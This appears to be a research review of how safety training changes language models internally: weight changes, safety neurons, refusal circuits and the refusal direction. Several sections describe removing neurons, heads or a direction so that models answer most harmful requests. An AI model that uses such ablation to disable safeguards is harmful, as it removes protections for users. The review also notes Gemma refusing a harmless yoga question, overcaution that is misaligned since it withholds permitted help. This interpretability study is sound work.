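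The DPO loss doesn't reward the model for losing the ability to write toxic text, so the model is likely to keep it. Anand and Getzen added a reward for moving the ten most negative value vectors away from their original values. They couldn't find a stable setting that changed those vectors enough to remove the negative content without damaging the model's language. But they tried only a few settings, so removal may still be possible.

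## Safety training on an artificial language with known rules

The toxicity experiments used a classifier to score how harmful a sentence was, and different classifiers gave different scores. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a small artificial language in which fixed rules determine whether a request is unsafe. They trained a small transformer on this language from scratch, then trained it to refuse unsafe requests. They could therefore also compare the model immediately before and after safety training, which is rarely possible with commercial models.

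They concluded that safety training makes a small change to the feed-forward weights. The change acts mainly on unsafe inputs and moves their activations away from those of safe inputs.

### Tasks and objects

Jain and colleagues treat a request as a task combined with an object. "Design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are harmless, but "design a bomb" is not. A model therefore has to consider both parts, because refusing every request that mentions bombs would wrongly block the history request, and refusing every design request would wrongly block the cycle request.

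In the artificial language, the object is a string of 15 to 25 symbols. Each task replaces every symbol with another according to a fixed one-to-one table, and each request contains two tasks, which the model applies in order. Suppose the first task turns a into b, b into c and c into a, and the second swaps a and b. The first task then turns "a c" into "b a", and the second turns that into "a b", the correct answer.

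The strings come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for expanding symbols step by step. A grammar of English might expand a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and then the noun phrase into an article and a noun. At the third of the artificial grammar's six levels, Jain and colleagues divided the intermediate symbols into two groups. Strings descended from one group stand for mostly harmless objects, such as cycles, and strings from the other stand for mostly dangerous ones, such as bombs. The ten tasks used in safety training fall into three kinds.

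| Number of tasks | With a mostly harmless object | With a mostly dangerous object |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | safe | safe |
| 6 | safe | unsafe |
| 2 | unsafe | unsafe |

A request is unsafe if both of its tasks are unsafe for its object. To judge six of the tasks, the model has to combine information about the task and the object. It can judge the other four from the task alone, much as the word "poison" suggests harm whatever the object.

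### Teaching the model to output "null"

The model has about three million parameters, six layers and a residual stream of 192 numbers. Jain and colleagues first trained it to predict strings and carry out every task, including the unsafe ones. They used four grammars in which the same task symbol stood for different tables, so the model had to read the string to know which table applied. This produced an instruction-tuned model, which follows instructions but has had no safety training.

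Safety training lasted 10,000 steps and used only one of the grammars. The target output was still the correct answer for safe requests, but for unsafe requests it was a "null" symbol in every position, representing stock refusals such as "I can't assist".

Jain and colleagues compared SFT, DPO and unlearning. SFT used only the preferred responses. DPO and unlearning also used rejected responses, which were the real answer to an unsafe request and the null output for a safe one. All three methods therefore taught the model what to output instead of the forbidden answer. Their version of DPO was slightly unusual because it gave the rejected response only a tenth to a fiftieth of the preferred response's weight. They ran each method at two learning rates, 0.0001 and 0.00001.

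The table gives the percentage of output symbols that matched each kind of answer.

| Method | Learning rate | Safe requests: correct answer | Unsafe requests: null | Unsafe requests: forbidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0001 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 51.6 |
| SFT | 0.00001 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 72.8 |
| DPO | 0.0001 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 11.8 |
| DPO | 0.00001 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 40.7 |
| Unlearning | 0.0001 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 5.0 |
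| Unlearning | 0.00001 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 31.2 |

All the methods worked almost perfectly by the first two measures. The last two columns add up to more than 100%, so they can't describe the same outputs. Jain and colleagues probably obtained the last column by giving the model the earlier symbols of the forbidden answer and checking whether it continued correctly.

If so, the training objectives explain why SFT did so much worse. SFT trains the model only on all-null answers to unsafe requests, so the model never learns what to do once a forbidden answer has begun. DPO and unlearning do train it for that situation, because they lower the likelihood of each symbol in the forbidden answer given the symbols before it.

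### A change that writes in a new direction

Jain and colleagues focused on the matrix whose rows are the neurons' key vectors in the model's last two layers. They found similar results for the matrix of value vectors. They call the key matrix W before safety training and W + ΔW afterwards.

Their explanation uses the null space of a matrix, the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) turns any input (a, b) into (a + b, 0). The input (1, −1) becomes (0, 0), so it lies in the null space.

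The outputs of W are also restricted to the form (c, 0), and the set of possible outputs is called the column space. W can never produce (0, 1), which is at right angles to the column space. All vectors at right angles to the column space form the left null space, which is the null space of W with its rows and columns swapped. This is the null space that matters for the weight change.

Suppose an unsafe request gives the layer the input (1, 2) and a safe request gives it (2, −1). Safety training adds a matrix ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.4).

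| Input | Output before | Added by ΔW | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, (1, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Safe, (2, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The unsafe input now produces an output that the old matrix could not have produced for any input, and later layers can use the new component to trigger a refusal. The safe input's output is unchanged. In the example, the layer still produces its old response of 3 to the unsafe input, although the paper's abstract describes the change as aligning unsafe inputs "into its weights' null space", which could be misread as meaning that the layer stops responding to them.

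To test for this pattern, Jain and colleagues found the main directions in which ΔW writes and measured how much of each lay outside the column space of W. The values were very high for the safety-trained models, but even a random direction would score about 0.87 out of 1, because W turns 192 numbers into 768 and its column space can have at most 192 dimensions. The better evidence is that the values were much higher than for a comparison model that had received more instruction training instead of safety training.

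Researchers could not identify safety training from this geometry alone, though, because other kinds of training produce a similar pattern. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on maths and code also changes weights mostly away from their main directions, while ordinary SFT changes them along those directions. However, the two papers use different measures.

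### Why the change mainly affects unsafe inputs

Jain and colleagues next looked at which inputs ΔW responds to. They took the vector entering the layer just before the model begins its answer, rescaled it to length 1, and measured ΔW's response along each of its main input directions. The response along the first few directions was large for unsafe requests and close to zero for safe ones. A subset of neurons aligned with the strongest direction produced most of the response.

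The update rule for key vectors helps explain this selectivity, because the inputs with the largest errors change the keys most. The instruction-tuned model already answered safe requests correctly, so nearly all the error came from unsafe requests, for which the target had just changed to null. The selectivity shows that the model learned where the new rule applies, but teaching it to output null for some arbitrary group of harmless requests would probably produce an equally selective ΔW.

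Jain and colleagues also changed the weights directly, replacing W with W + αΔW and varying α from 0, the instruction-tuned model, to 1.5, which exaggerates the effect of safety training. Safe and unsafe activations moved further apart as α increased. After SFT, values above 1 made the model more resistant to unsafe requests in unfamiliar forms, with little loss on safe requests. This did not hold for DPO or unlearning. *LoX* (2025) describes a similar effect in a real language model, where extending the strongest directions of the safety update made safety training harder to undo with later fine-tuning.

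These interventions show that ΔW is responsible for refusal, but not that the part of ΔW outside the column space is. A sharper test would remove the parts outside and inside the column space separately and check which removal stops the model from refusing.

### Separation by layer

If ΔW moves unsafe inputs in a new direction, their activations should form a separate cluster. For each layer, Jain and colleagues calculated the average activation over safe requests and the average over unsafe ones. They then gave each request a score:

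τ = distance to the unsafe average − distance to the safe average

A request whose activation is 5 units from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe average scores 5 − 2 = 3. Safe requests should have positive scores and unsafe requests negative ones. The gap between the two groups' average scores measures how well the layer separates them.

The gap was largest in the deeper layers, and it was wider after DPO and unlearning than after SFT, and wider with the higher learning rate. A weakness of τ is that it also grows if all the activations get larger. But Jain and colleagues found that separation also increased on a second measure, which divides the variation between the clusters by the variation within them. In the later layers, an algorithm without labels could also sort the activations into safe and unsafe groups.

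In the last layer after DPO, a single direction accounted for 62% of the variation within the cluster of unsafe requests but only 12% within the cluster of safe ones. One would expect this if ΔW pushed all unsafe requests in roughly the same direction by different amounts. It does not mean that safety occupies its own linear subspace, and Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no such subspace in five Llama and Qwen models.

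Safety training also affected how sensitive the model was to small changes in its input. Jain and colleagues measured this as the length of the gradient of the model's highest output score with respect to the input. Sensitivity fell for unsafe requests, especially after DPO and unlearning, and rose for safe ones. They note that the fall makes sense because unsafe requests all have nearly the same preferred output. In the artificial language that output is always null, so the details of a request no longer matter once the model has recognised it as unsafe. Chatbots' refusals vary more and often mention the topic, so the effect may be weaker in chatbots.

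Jain and colleagues likewise argue that safety training fails on unfamiliar phrasing because such inputs produce activations close to those of safe requests, which ΔW hardly changes. *Mood Matters* (2026) attributes some of these failures in real models to a lack of linguistic variety in safety training data, and finds that adding variety reduces them.

### Checks on Llama models

To see whether the results held outside the artificial language, Jain and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions. They built 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions that each paired a task with an object, such as "design" with "cycle" or "bomb". They wrote about 50 by hand, generated the rest with GPT-4, and used 100 for the evaluation.

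The clustering result also held in both model families, with safe and unsafe instructions further apart in the chat versions than in the base versions. In Llama-2, the separation grew steadily as the researchers moved the weights from the base model towards the chat model. Training moved the activations for unsafe instructions further out of the space occupied by the base model's activations than it moved those for safe instructions, and this difference was larger in deeper layers.

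The weight change in Llama-2 also lay largely outside the column space of the old weights, but this is weaker evidence than in the small model. Llama-2's feed-forward layers expand 4,096 numbers to 11,008, so even a random change would score about 0.79. Meta never released a version of Llama-2 with instruction training alone, so the ΔW that Jain and colleagues measured mixes the effects of learning to follow instructions with those of learning to refuse. The sensitivity result and the comparison between SFT, DPO and unlearning come from the small model.

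The instructions also limit what the Llama clusters can show. Many unsafe instructions use words such as "hijack", "steal" and "poison", while the safe ones use words such as "write", "teach" and "compose". A model could separate the two sets by vocabulary alone, whereas the artificial language often requires it to combine task and object.

Jain and colleagues report that the base version of Llama-2 did not form separate clusters, but later work suggests that it probably still contained the information needed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports results for linear probes trained on three base models with no alignment training and on their aligned counterparts. The probes' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and 0.946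 to 0.976 for the aligned ones.

These findings are compatible, because a probe can use one informative direction even if the two groups differ very little in the others, while τ depends on the total distance and does not detect a small difference. Safety training therefore seems to amplify a distinction already present in base models. Experiments on the artificial language could not have shown this, because before safety training its "unsafe" requests shared only the arbitrary rules that would later make them unsafe.

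### From the toy model to larger ones

An artificial language is useful for testing whether a mechanism is possible and for isolating its causes. Using one, Jain and colleagues could attribute the weight change ΔW to safety training more confidently than the Llama comparison allows. These experiments don't show whether larger models refuse in the same way, and even small models can learn to refuse in different ways.

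Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained a two-layer transformer to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, using examples in the prompt to work out which. They then trained it to refuse one of these tasks. If pretraining had mixed the tasks evenly from the start, refusal depended on attention in the second layer, and the feed-forward layer there did not contribute. If one task had dominated early pretraining, both contributed, and the model was less likely to refuse the permitted task by mistake.

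In both cases, refusal training reused the components that had mattered most for the original tasks. Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how far this applies to larger models. But their result makes it risky to generalise from one toy model about which components produce refusal, especially since Jain and colleagues concentrated on feed-forward weights and did not compare them with attention.

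In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) made that comparison in real models by copying weights from a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training. Their largest test used a 28-layer model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and 100 harmful prompts that only the safety-trained version refused. Copying all the feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. Copying feed-forward weights also produced more refusals than copying attention weights in a pair of Llama-3.1 models.

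This supports the focus on feed-forward layers, though part of the gap may be due to size, since the feed-forward layers contain about seven times as many weights as the attention heads in the 28-layer model. The transplant was also less selective than ΔW in the artificial language. It made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, although Zong and colleagues had chosen prompts that the safety-trained model wrongly refused.

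The effect also appeared in different layers. Jain and colleagues studied the last two layers because separation was strongest there. When Zong and colleagues copied feed-forward weights four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect, producing 13 refusals, while the last four layers produced 7. The results may differ because separation accumulates with depth, so it can be largest near the output even if the weights that start it are in much earlier layers.

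Later work also found evidence that alignment training reorganises weights in real models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this by removing weights important for harmful responses. Removing them from aligned models reduced harmful output with less damage to other abilities than removing them from their pretrained versions. This separation between harmful output and other abilities emerged gradually across training checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B.

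## Feed-forward neurons that change when a model is trained to be harmless

Zong and colleagues found that copying feed-forward weights from a safety-trained model carried over far more refusals than copying attention weights. But a feed-forward layer in a model of that size has more than 10,000 neurons, and their experiment didn't show which ones mattered. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for individual neurons by comparing activations before and after DPO on harmlessness data.

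One study found that about 20,000 neurons in each model, or 3% to 6% of the total, account for most of the safety that DPO adds. Later studies defined safety neurons differently and found other sets, some of them mostly in attention layers.

### Training that could only rescale neurons

Chen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, first with SFT on 110,046 conversations between people and chatbots, then with DPO on 42,537 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people tried to get harmful answers out of a model. Both stages used (IA)³, which freezes every original weight and learns one multiplier per neuron. If a neuron's activation is 0.8 and its multiplier is 1.25, the neuron adds 1.0 times its value vector to the residual stream instead of 0.8 times. Llama-2 has 352,256 neurons, so training adjusted 352,256 multipliers, equal to about 0.005% of the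 model's parameter count. Each neuron keeps its key and value vectors, so it is reasonable to compare the same neuron across models.

Responses were scored with the cost model from *Safe RLHF*, where lower means safer and a score above 0 counts as harmful. A list of pranks to play on a senile person scored 23.4, and a refusal to help steal an ambulance scored −19.6. On BeaverTails, a set of questions for testing safety, Llama-2 averaged 2.2 as a base model, −2.4 after SFT and −11.8 after DPO. Meta's own chat version of Llama-2 scored −14.0. A model can therefore learn most of this behaviour by changing only how strongly its existing neurons contribute. The toxicity experiments suggested the same, but training in those experiments could change any weight.

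### The change score

A neuron's change score measures how differently it activates in two models. Chen and colleagues gave the SFT model 200 prompts and let it write up to 256 tokens in reply to each. Both models then read the same prompts and replies, which produced about 40,000 pairs of activations per neuron. If a is the activation in the SFT model and a′ the activation in the DPO model, the score is

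S = √(average of (a′ − a)² over all response tokens)

If the differences on three tokens are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, their squares average 0.02, and the score is the square root of that, about 0.14. Squaring keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. Most neurons barely changed. In Llama-2, only 876 scored above 0.1.

The formula does not measure harm. The score also tends to be higher for neurons that were already very active, because multiplying an activation of 4 by 1.05 changes it by 0.2, while multiplying an activation of 0.1 by 1.5 changes it by only 0.05. A neuron with a high score is therefore only a candidate for one that responds to harmful content.

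### Patching at every token

Activation patching usually measures the effect on a single next token, which isn't enough here because a response can start out harmless and become harmful later. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat the patch for every token of the response, a procedure they call dynamic activation patching.

Suppose a user asks for help stealing an ambulance. The researchers run the DPO model on the prompt and record the activations of the chosen neurons. They then run the SFT model on the same prompt with those activations inserted, while its other neurons work as usual, and it predicts a token, perhaps "I". The researchers append "I" to the prompt and repeat both steps, recording new activations for each token, until the response ends or reaches 128 tokens.

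Patching the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores made the SFT version of Llama-2 about as safe as the DPO version, with an average cost of −12.0 on BeaverTails. A set of this size makes up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Patching random sets of 20,000 neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. The benefit shrank quickly when the researchers patched 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking. Patching raised the SFT models' perplexity on Wikipedia articles by at most 0.1, so the safety gain did not come from damaging their ability to model language.

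### How much of the gain the neurons restore

Chen and colleagues report that patching recovers over 90% of DPO's safety performance. They seem to have divided the patched model's score by the DPO model's score, which includes safety that the SFT model already had. The table instead uses their published scores to calculate the share of the improvement from SFT to DPO that the patch restored. The search used prompts from HH-RLHF, not from any of the four test sets.

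| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

The effect clearly transfers to new prompts, but only three of the twelve shares exceed 90%, none of them for Gemma. In 2025 Chen and colleagues published a revised version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, whose abstract keeps the 90% figure. According to Papernotes' summary, the revision adds a fourth model, Qwen2.5-3B, and measures the share of the gain directly. The summary lists shares from 68% to 101% for the patched SFT models.

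The comparison with random neurons is weaker than it looks, because most neurons hardly changed during DPO and copying over an almost identical activation can't have much effect.

It is also unclear how much of the safety comes from the 20,000 neurons themselves. A late neuron's activation in the DPO model depends on that model's earlier layers, so inserting the activation also brings in the effects of multipliers outside the chosen set. This matters most in Llama-2 and Mistral, where the highest-scoring neurons are mainly in deep layers, while in Gemma they are mainly in the first and last layers. A cleaner test would give the SFT model only the 20,000 multipliers that DPO learned for these neurons and measure how much safer the model became.

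The ranking is very stable. Chen and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds, and the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

### What the neurons write

Chen and colleagues took the neurons in Llama-2 that matter most for harmlessness, projected their value vectors onto the vocabulary, and found no words related to safety, such as "sorry" or "illegal". One neuron promotes words to do with food, another conjunctions and a third closing brackets. The toxic neurons in GPT-2, by contrast, promoted swear words and insults. The method's weakness in lower layers doesn't explain the result, because most of the neurons they list are between layers 26 and 30 of 32, where such projections are usually informative.

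Many small effects on ordinary words may add up to a refusal, much as small shifts along the toxicity direction added up in the earlier experiments. Some of these neurons may also control style, since a refusal has different punctuation and sentence structure from a list of instructions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they identified which neurons affect safety but not how those neurons do so.

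### A neuron account of the alignment tax

Training a model to be more harmless often makes it less helpful, and vice versa. Researchers call this trade-off the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues propose that helpfulness and harmlessness depend on the same neurons but require them to activate differently.

They tested the overlap by training on seven preference datasets, covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction, and ranking the neurons by change score each time. In Llama-2 and Mistral, the rankings for safety and helpfulness correlated highly with each other and much less with the rankings for the other skills. Gemma's ranking for one small safety dataset did not fit this pattern, and they attribute the exception to too little training data.

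Next they took the roughly 15,000 neurons that ranked highly for both harmlessness and helpfulness, and patched their activations between two DPO models, one trained to be harmless and the other to be helpful. Inserting the helpful Llama-2's activations into the harmless Llama-2 raised its helpfulness score by 9.3, but also raised its harmfulness score (cost) by 9.7. Inserting the harmless model's activations into the helpful one lowered its harmfulness score by 12.9 and its helpfulness score by 3.5. The scores for Mistral and Gemma changed in the same directions, but by smaller amounts.

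These results show that the shared neurons can move a model along the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, but they are weaker evidence that these neurons cause it. Chen and colleagues measured helpfulness and safety on BeaverTails. The two conflict on harmful questions, such as the serial-killer prompt in *Safe RLHF*, so some of the trade-off comes from the questions. Users notice the alignment tax mainly as worse help with innocent requests, so a test of it would need to include such requests. The experiment also did not compare the shared neurons with neurons that changed in only one of the two models. If patching 15,000 of those had a similar effect, the overlap would explain little about the trade-off.

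### Predicting an unsafe answer before the model writes it

Chen and colleagues also used the neurons to build a detector. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, labelled the prompt by whether the model's response scored above 0, and trained a linear probe to predict the label. A probe on 1,500 of Llama-2's safety neurons, trained on BeaverTails, was right 79.4% of the time on average across four other sets of prompts. Always guessing the more common label would have been right 55% to 66% of the time, depending on the set. When a similar detector was used to block responses in advance, the responses it let through were safer on average, even for models already trained with DPO.

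But the safety neurons contribute very little to this success. A probe on 1,500 random neurons from the same layers was right 78.8% of the time. The gap was larger with 150 neurons of each kind, where the probe was right 77.8% of the time on safety neurons and 75.0% on random ones. So random neurons that had no effect when patched can still predict unsafe responses almost as well. The filter's scores also leave out the responses it blocked, so a filter that rejected many harmless requests could score just as well.

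### Safety neurons in attention layers

The main limit of this study is that Chen and colleagues applied (IA)³ only to feed-forward layers, and then searched only those layers for safety neurons. Attention heads could react to altered inputs, but their weights could not change, so the study could not have found any changes that ordinary alignment training makes to them. They note that developers often train all of a model's weights, and that the effect of doing so on safety neurons is unknown.

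Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, included attention and got a very different answer. They count any single row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, whether it belongs to attention or to a feed-forward layer. Instead of comparing two models, they examined models that were already aligned. A neuron N is important for a query x if removing it changes the layer's output h(x) by at least a threshold ε:

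‖h without N(x) − h(x)‖ ≥ ε

A neuron counts as a safety neuron if it passes this test for every harmful query in a collection.

Removing about 0.5% of neurons on this basis made three chat models answer most harmful requests. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. These results are averages over three test sets.

| Model | Attack success rate, original | Random neurons removed | Safety neurons removed |
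|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% |

The definition doesn't involve refusal or harmless queries, so it would also include neurons that the model needs for every sentence it processes. Most of the neurons don't seem to be of that kind, because removing them lowered average accuracy on general knowledge and maths questions by only 1 to 3 points.

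In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention and 23% in feed-forward layers. Those in the early layers mattered most for refusal. Removing the safety neurons in the first 10 layers almost completely disabled refusal in Llama-2 and Mistral, while Llama-3 required removing those in the first 16. When Zhao and colleagues started from the last layer instead, refusal broke down only after they had removed nearly all the safety neurons.

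The 77% figure is hard to interpret. Testing every neuron separately would have been very slow, so Zhao and colleagues used shortcuts. For feed-forward neurons, they measured the size of what each neuron adds to the residual stream. For attention neurons, they measured the change in attention weights. These quantities are on different scales, so if the same threshold applies to both, the split between attention and feed-forward layers depends partly on the difference in scale.

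The two studies may still both be right, because they test for different things. Suppose an early attention head copies information about the word "steal" to the last token of the prompt. Removing that head could stop the refusal even if alignment training never changed it, because later neurons would no longer receive the information. Zhao and colleagues would find this head, but Chen and colleagues would miss it because training hadn't changed it. According to Papernotes, the 2025 revision reports that patching in neurons located by Zhao's method typically restored between −10% and 30% of DPO's safety gain. We would expect this result if those neurons work much the same way before and after training. However, the comparison also favours feed-forward neurons, since they were the only components the training could rescale.

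Zhao and colleagues showed that training only the neurons they had identified can make a model refuse. When they updated those neurons in the base version of Llama-2, using 50 examples of refusals, the average attack success rate fell from 98.8% to 5.3%. Ordinary training can change every weight, so it may not work the same way.

The studies also disagree about whether safety transfers between languages. Zhao and colleagues found that the safety neurons of any two languages usually overlapped by less than 30%, and concluded that safety does not transfer. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, amplified English safety neurons in feed-forward layers and saw fewer harmful responses in several other languages, although the benefit varied a lot. *Who Transfers Safety?* also reports a very small set of neurons that regulates safety across languages.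 Some safety could transfer despite a low overlap if the few shared neurons have large effects.

### Testing neurons one at a time

Patching or removing thousands of neurons together can show that the group matters, but not that each neuron does. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested neurons individually in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text and ranged from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The search covered feed-forward layers and attention outputs.

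To narrow down roughly a million candidates, Li and colleagues compared activations on harmful requests that a model refused with activations on harmless requests that it answered. This comparison cannot separate the effect of harm from that of refusal. It left about 2,000 candidates per model, and the researchers ran a causal test on the 500 strongest.

In that test, the researchers replaced one neuron's activation with its average on harmless requests. Many earlier studies set activations to zero, which a neuron may almost never reach, so the resulting disruption can look like an effect on safety. The researchers then measured how much substituting the harmless average lowered the probability that the response would open with a standard refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", averaged over 250 harmful requests.

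Patching any neuron can shift this probability a little, so they also patched 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool. If the control patches lower the probability by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, then a candidate that lowers it by 0.010 has an effect 4.5 standard deviations larger than the control average.

At the usual 5% significance level, about 25 of 500 neurons would pass the test by chance even if none of them mattered. Li and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which makes the threshold stricter so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the neurons that pass are false positives.

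Their last step was to search for backup neurons, which take over only when the usual ones stop working. They held all the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and reran the whole search on the altered model, then did both again. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set.

The final sets contained 48 to 130 neurons, less than 0.01% of each model. In the models for which Li and colleagues plotted the neurons by layer, most were in the middle feed-forward layers. Patching a whole set lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests similar to those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different dataset. With harmful images instead of text, the same method found at most nine neurons per model, and patching them had no consistent effect on new images.

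Some of these neurons seem to affect only how a model phrases its refusals. On the other dataset, patching made standard refusal phrases 23.5 points less common in Gemma-4-31B, but refusals fell by only 2 points when a second model judged the responses. Gemma had mostly stopped using "I cannot" and was declining in other words. The causal test is more likely to select such neurons because it uses only the opening of the response. The same problem could inflate the attack success rates that Zhao and colleagues report, since they also relied on matching keywords.

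### Searching for heads and neurons together

Testing neurons one at a time can miss components that matter only in combination. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Each attention head and feed-forward neuron gets a mask of 1 (keep) or 0 (remove), and gradient descent learns which masks to set to 0. Gradient descent can't directly adjust a value that jumps between 0 and 1, so SafeSeek stores a number between 0 and 1 for each mask, rounds it when running the model, and calculates gradients as if it had not been rounded.

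SafeSeek learns two sets of masks at once from 100 examples. One set should leave a large network that answers harmful requests but keeps its other abilities. The other should leave a network that still refuses, and extra loss terms keep this network tiny and limit its overlap with the large one.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%. The tiny network, which kept only 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons, had an attack success rate of 0%. This second result is much weaker evidence, because a model that has lost almost all its components may be unable to write anything coherent, harmful or not. Yu and colleagues encountered this problem in a related experiment on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. One variant of their method reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but the model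 also scored 0% on school maths problems, and they attributed the low rate to the model's collapse.

They also repeated the search with only attention heads or only neurons, which is relevant to the disagreement about where safety neurons are. AgentHarm is a separate test of harmful requests, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Removed from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Attack success rate | Attack success rate on AgentHarm | Fall in MMLU score |
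|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 7.9% | – |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 10.4 points |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | 5.5 points |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 5.5 points |

Removing neurons alone disabled refusal at least as thoroughly as removing both neurons and heads. Removing heads alone had less effect on refusal and did more damage to general knowledge. These results fit Chen's focus on neurons better than Zhao's finding that most safety neurons are in attention. The comparison isn't entirely fair to attention, because a head is much larger than a neuron and removing one also removes its other functions. SafeSeek's neurons can also include units inside the attention matrices, so the neurons-only result may not come from feed-forward layers alone. Since Yu and colleagues searched only a finished model, the table shows which components refusal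 depends on after training, but not which ones training changed.

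## The refusal direction before, during and after alignment training

Several searches for safety neurons covered only finished models, so they could not show whether a component had worked the same way before alignment training. Directions in the residual stream are easier to compare across versions of a model, because researchers can extract a direction from one version and test it in another. They have used such tests to study whether alignment training creates a model's internal response to harmful content or connects an existing response to refusal.

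Most of the evidence suggests that alignment training connects a model's existing distinction between harmful and harmless prompts to refusal. Base models already make this distinction, but a direction extracted from a base model usually has little control over refusal in the trained model. Training must therefore do more than amplify an existing signal.

### A direction that controls refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the idea of a refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they calculated the difference between the mean activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each chat-template token after the instruction. These tokens are the fixed text that marks where the user's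 turn ends and the model's begins. They then tested the resulting directions on a separate set of prompts and kept the one that most controlled refusal while least disturbing other behaviour.

Removing that one direction from the residual stream made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on most general tests, so the drop in refusals did not come from general damage to the models.

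Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and they acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Their prompts can't distinguish these possibilities, because the chat models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones.

### The same pattern in base models

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues checked whether the refusal direction exists before chat training. They took the direction from a chat model, ran harmful and harmless instructions through both that model and its base model, and measured the cosine between each activation and the direction. In all four pairs of models they report, the cosines were high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in both the base model and the chat model. They concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety training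 repurposes it for refusal.

This fits the earlier finding that linear probes can separate harmful from harmless prompts in base models. Like a probe, though, the test doesn't show that later layers use the direction. Some of the pattern may also reflect differences in topic or style, because the harmful prompts came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

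### Moving a base model's direction into a trained model

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) extracted a new refusal direction from each base model and tried to use it to control the trained versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base direction had a very low cosine similarity with the direction from each trained version. The table gives the percentage of responses that opened with a standard refusal phrase, for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

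| Trained model | Harmful prompts: no change | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless prompts: no change | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |

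The base direction mostly failed, but it worked in two cases. Adding it to the SFT version of Llama made the model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, and removing it from Qwen cut refusals of harmful prompts from 85% to 13%. Du and colleagues treat the Llama result as an anomaly and suggest that the SFT model may be unusually prone to refusing. Adding a random direction of the same length would have helped test that. They also count Qwen as a failure, which seems too harsh for the removal test.

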